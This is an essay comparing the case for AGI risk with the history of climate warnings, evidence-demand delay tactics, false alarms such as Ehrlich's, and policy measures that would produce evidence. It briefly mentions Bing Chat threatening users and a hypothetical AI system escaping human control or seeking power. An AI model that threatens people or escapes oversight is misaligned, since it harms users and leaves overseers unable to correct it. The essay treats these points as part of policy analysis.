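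*Notes from the other existential risk* (2026), by a climate campaigner, lists mistakes for AI safety advocates to avoid. One was treating a target as the point where disaster begins. Many people came to believe this about 1.5°C of warming, although scientists had never said it, and when 2024 became the first full year above that level, campaigners had to explain that all was not lost. The campaigner sees the same mistake in arguments about the exact date when AGI will arrive. Another mistake was treating adaptation as surrender. In 1992 Al Gore called the belief that we can adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness". He had changed his mind by 2008, but flood defences and similar measures remained underfunded.

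The campaigner also doubts that a disaster would prompt people to act. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 did not lead to action on the scale of the problem. The reaction to the attack on Hugging Face was familiar. People were shocked, others explained that it was only a test with the guardrails off, and news coverage moved on. The campaigner uses the writer Roman Krznaric's theory that rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ready-to-use ideas at the same time. AI safety has plenty of ideas but no broad movement yet. Fear of rogue AI may not create one, because only 27 per cent of people in an Anthropic survey chose it as a worry, compared with 64 per cent who chose job losses.

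This advice is useful to anyone who already believes in the danger, but it isn't a reason to believe in it, because people could use the same methods to build a movement against a danger that didn't exist.

### What the two problems have in common

With both climate change and AI, the benefits come first and the worst harm would come later. The harm is also shared much more widely than the benefits. A driver gets the whole benefit of a journey and suffers only a tiny part of the warming it causes. An AI company earns the revenue from a stronger model, while everyone bears the risk that it goes wrong. The company's staff would die in an extinction too, but they may reason that a competitor would build the model if they didn't, so stopping would make them only slightly safer.

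That reasoning makes delay attractive even to people who accept the danger. A government that restricts its own coal plants or AI laboratories bears all the losses, while other countries share the benefit. Climate negotiators have struggled with this problem for more than 30 years. AI might be easier because a handful of companies build the most advanced models, whereas billions of people burn fossil fuels. *Notes from the other existential risk* mentions this difference, but also says that AI is harder in another way, because people have been promised that it will cure cancer and nobody promised that of fossil fuels.

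In both cases, companies also hold some of the best evidence. Exxon's internal forecasts stayed marked as proprietary for years, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. But Anthropic let METR publish an alarming conclusion, whereas Exxon's chief executive disputed what his company's forecasts showed.

### Demands for evidence as a delaying tactic

A company that wants to delay regulation can say that nobody has proved its product dangerous, without having to prove it safe. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that companies have used in debates about tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They give readers three quotations and ask which are about AI. The quotations come from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper by the physicist Fred Singer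 against climate action, and members of Congress who in 2024 opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic AI risk. All three say that current evidence doesn't justify the proposed action, and they are hard to tell apart.

The tactic can work without anyone faking data, because individual studies of a difficult question often reach different conclusions. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) presents a computer model of how the tobacco industry used this to influence public opinion. Suppose, for illustration, that a substance is dangerous and each small study has a 70 per cent chance of detecting the danger. Out of 100 honest studies, about 30 will miss it. If a company publicises only those 30, everything it says is true, but people who hear nothing else will conclude that the substance is safe. A campaigner could mislead people about AI in the same way by publicising only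 the tests in which models misbehaved.

Casper and colleagues add that the available evidence about AI is already biased, because companies choose what to publish and some harms are much easier to measure than others. For example, Microsoft released Bing Chat in February 2023, and it sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Casper and colleagues also criticise a 2024 article in which 17 researchers called for strong evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Five of the 17 had ties to companies that regulation might affect, but the article did not list those ties. A note added later said that some authors had other affiliations, but did not name them.

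Similar words don't show similar motives, though. Honest scientists often ask for more evidence, and the people who asked for it before the Y2K scare were largely right. Casper and colleagues themselves warn readers not to treat everyone who calls for evidence-based AI policy as part of one camp. Their argument is more useful as advice on what governments should do about the uncertainty.

Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what companies may do, such as a ban on a food ingredient, from rules about how they do it, such as a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet. Weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban. But it is a reason to require companies to register their models, assess the risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, because these requirements produce the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures.

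Some object that the paperwork would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to do the most demanding parts. Others object that disclosure would lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues accept that it might, but only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers, and they think a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information. Their replies are mostly convincing, but they don't address the risk that regulators would misread a large number of alarming reports, or that small developers would struggle with requirements that large ones can easily meet.

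The distinction also gives us a fair way to recognise delay, which is to check whether people who ask for proof support the measures that would provide it. Those who do are probably sincere, while those who oppose the measures make the demand harder to meet. Narayanan and Kapoor pass this test, since they oppose drastic action but want governments to reduce the uncertainty.

AI companies show little sign of overwhelming American regulators with research. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined the evidence in public comments on federal AI policy. It found that businesses did not provide more technical information than others or cite formal literature more often. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. But the study covers only formal comments, and the tobacco industry had its greatest influence elsewhere, through the research it paid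 for and the doubts it spread among the public.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Climate forecasts connect a measured cause to a measured effect through well-tested physics. Charney and colleagues put the direct heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide at about 4 watts per square metre, and were fairly confident this was right to within 25 per cent. Scientists had checked the method of calculation in laboratories and against satellite measurements. From this heating, Charney and colleagues estimated that the warming would be between 1.5°C and 4.5°C.

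The 1979 Charney report estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for AGI. METR can measure the length of tasks that AI models can complete, but there is no agreed way to convert the ability to complete month-long tasks into a probability of catastrophe. In a Forecasting Research Institute study, sceptics and worried experts still gave estimates of the risk that differed by a factor of about 170 after weeks of discussion. The top of the Charney range was only three times the bottom, and the whole range was well above zero.

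Defenders of the comparison can reply that climate science also began with a measured rise and a plausible mechanism. President Johnson's advisers could not calculate the warming in 1965, but they were right to take it seriously. That reply is fair, and 1965 is probably the most favourable date to choose for a comparison with AI. But even by then, scientists had understood for decades why carbon dioxide traps heat. Instrumental convergence gives a reason why a capable system might seek power, but no equation for how often it will.

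The timing of the harm is also different. Warming builds up over decades, so people can check forecasts against each year's temperatures and adjust their policies as they learn. An AI system that escaped human control might do most of its damage before anyone could learn from it. If so, waiting for visible harm would be an even worse policy for AI than for climate change. But for the same reason, forecasters of an AI catastrophe can't build the kind of track record that made climate modellers believable.

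The two risks are partly alike, since the oceans could hide the danger of warming for decades, as Charney and colleagues described, and AI could also do its damage gradually. But AI is changing much faster. Four years passed between Hansen's testimony and the 1992 convention, which was quick for an international treaty. If AI time horizons keep doubling every seven months, they will grow more than a hundredfold in four years. On the other hand, a company can delete a dangerous model that is still under its control, whereas Charney and colleagues expected carbon dioxide levels to take centuries to fall. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, however, once people have downloaded it.

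The companies have also behaved differently. Exxon's leaders played down a danger that their scientists had forecast, while the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public statement that their own technology might cause extinction. But OpenAI still opposed a specific law, California's AI safety bill SB 1047, in 2024, a year after its head, Sam Altman, signed the statement. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, repeated the older argument for delay that year, writing that governments should keep the existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems.

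Exxon's forecasts are good evidence partly because the company had reason to hope they were wrong. A public warning from an AI company is harder to interpret, because it might also advertise how powerful the company's product is. AI companies' private estimates of the danger would be more informative, particularly if they differed from their public statements.

### Alarms that proved wrong

People who compare AGI with climate change have chosen a warning that came true, but many other warnings did not. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. The famines of that decade, including one in Bangladesh, were terrible but killed far fewer people. The world's population has more than doubled since 1968. In 1980 Ehrlich bet the economist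 Julian Simon that five metals would be more expensive ten years later. He lost, because all five were cheaper after adjusting for inflation.

Acting on a false alarm can also do harm. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and stopped after some of them developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. In the 1970s some people also feared a new ice age, a false alarm that Exxon's scientists dismissed.

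Suppose that serious scientists issue 100 warnings, of which ten are correct, and that governments at first ignore 90 per cent of the correct warnings and 90 per cent of the false alarms. They will then ignore nine correct warnings and 81 false alarms. A historian who studied only the correct warnings would conclude that people nearly always recognise danger too late. But an ignored warning has a 10 per cent chance of being correct (9 out of 90), the same as any other warning. In this invented example, we cannot judge whether a warning is true from the fact that people are ignoring it.

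The tobacco, acid rain and ozone debates have the same selection problem when used as evidence about AI. People remember them as cases of delay because the danger was real, and hardly anyone writes a history of the false alarms that governments sensibly ignored. The sceptics' examples are selected too, since Ehrlich is famous for having been so confident and so wrong. We also tend to forget warnings that people acted on in time. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases from spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed to limit them in 1987.

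These cases are more useful if we ask what we could have noticed about each warning when it was new. Ehrlich was right that the population was growing fast, but he wrongly assumed that farmers could not keep up, even though the agronomist Norman Borlaug had been breeding more productive wheat in Mexico since the 1940s. Charney and colleagues looked hard for effects that might cancel the warming, such as an increase in low cloud, and explained why they thought these would not be enough.

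The argument about AGI has something in common with both the climate warnings and Ehrlich's forecasts of mass famine. AI capability has kept rising, often faster than worried forecasters expected, so their forecasts have held up better than Ehrlich's. But whether this rise leads to disaster depends on how well people respond, which Ehrlich misjudged. Sceptics can point to better monitoring, training and security as the equivalent of Borlaug's high-yield wheat, which helped prevent famine. Worried people can answer that the wheat was already growing in fields when Ehrlich wrote, while nobody has yet shown a method that keeps a system more capable than people under control.

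### Late compared with what?

The climate case refutes one common argument for dismissing AGI risk, that governments would have acted by now if the danger were real. Someone could have said the same about global warming in 1985, six years after Charney's report, and would have been wrong. Recognition can lag well behind good evidence, even when the people who have that evidence are trying to be heard.

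The comparison with climate change cannot show that AGI risk is being recognised late, because the two sides disagree about whether there is a risk to recognise. A sceptic who accepts every fact about Keeling, Charney and Exxon has no reason to raise her estimate of the danger from AI, unless that estimate depended on trusting governments to react in time.

We can still ask whether governments have been slow to collect evidence without first deciding how dangerous AI is. When Casper and colleagues checked their 15 measures in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, and Britain and the United States one each. Laws have changed since, but a count like this can show that governments have been slow to collect evidence even if AGI turns out to be safe.

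Better evidence could also strengthen or weaken the comparison with climate change. Charney's group tested the case for concern by looking for reasons the warming might be negligible, and reported finding none. The closest equivalent for AGI is the Forecasting Research Institute's exchange between worried experts and sceptics, who did not reach a shared conclusion.
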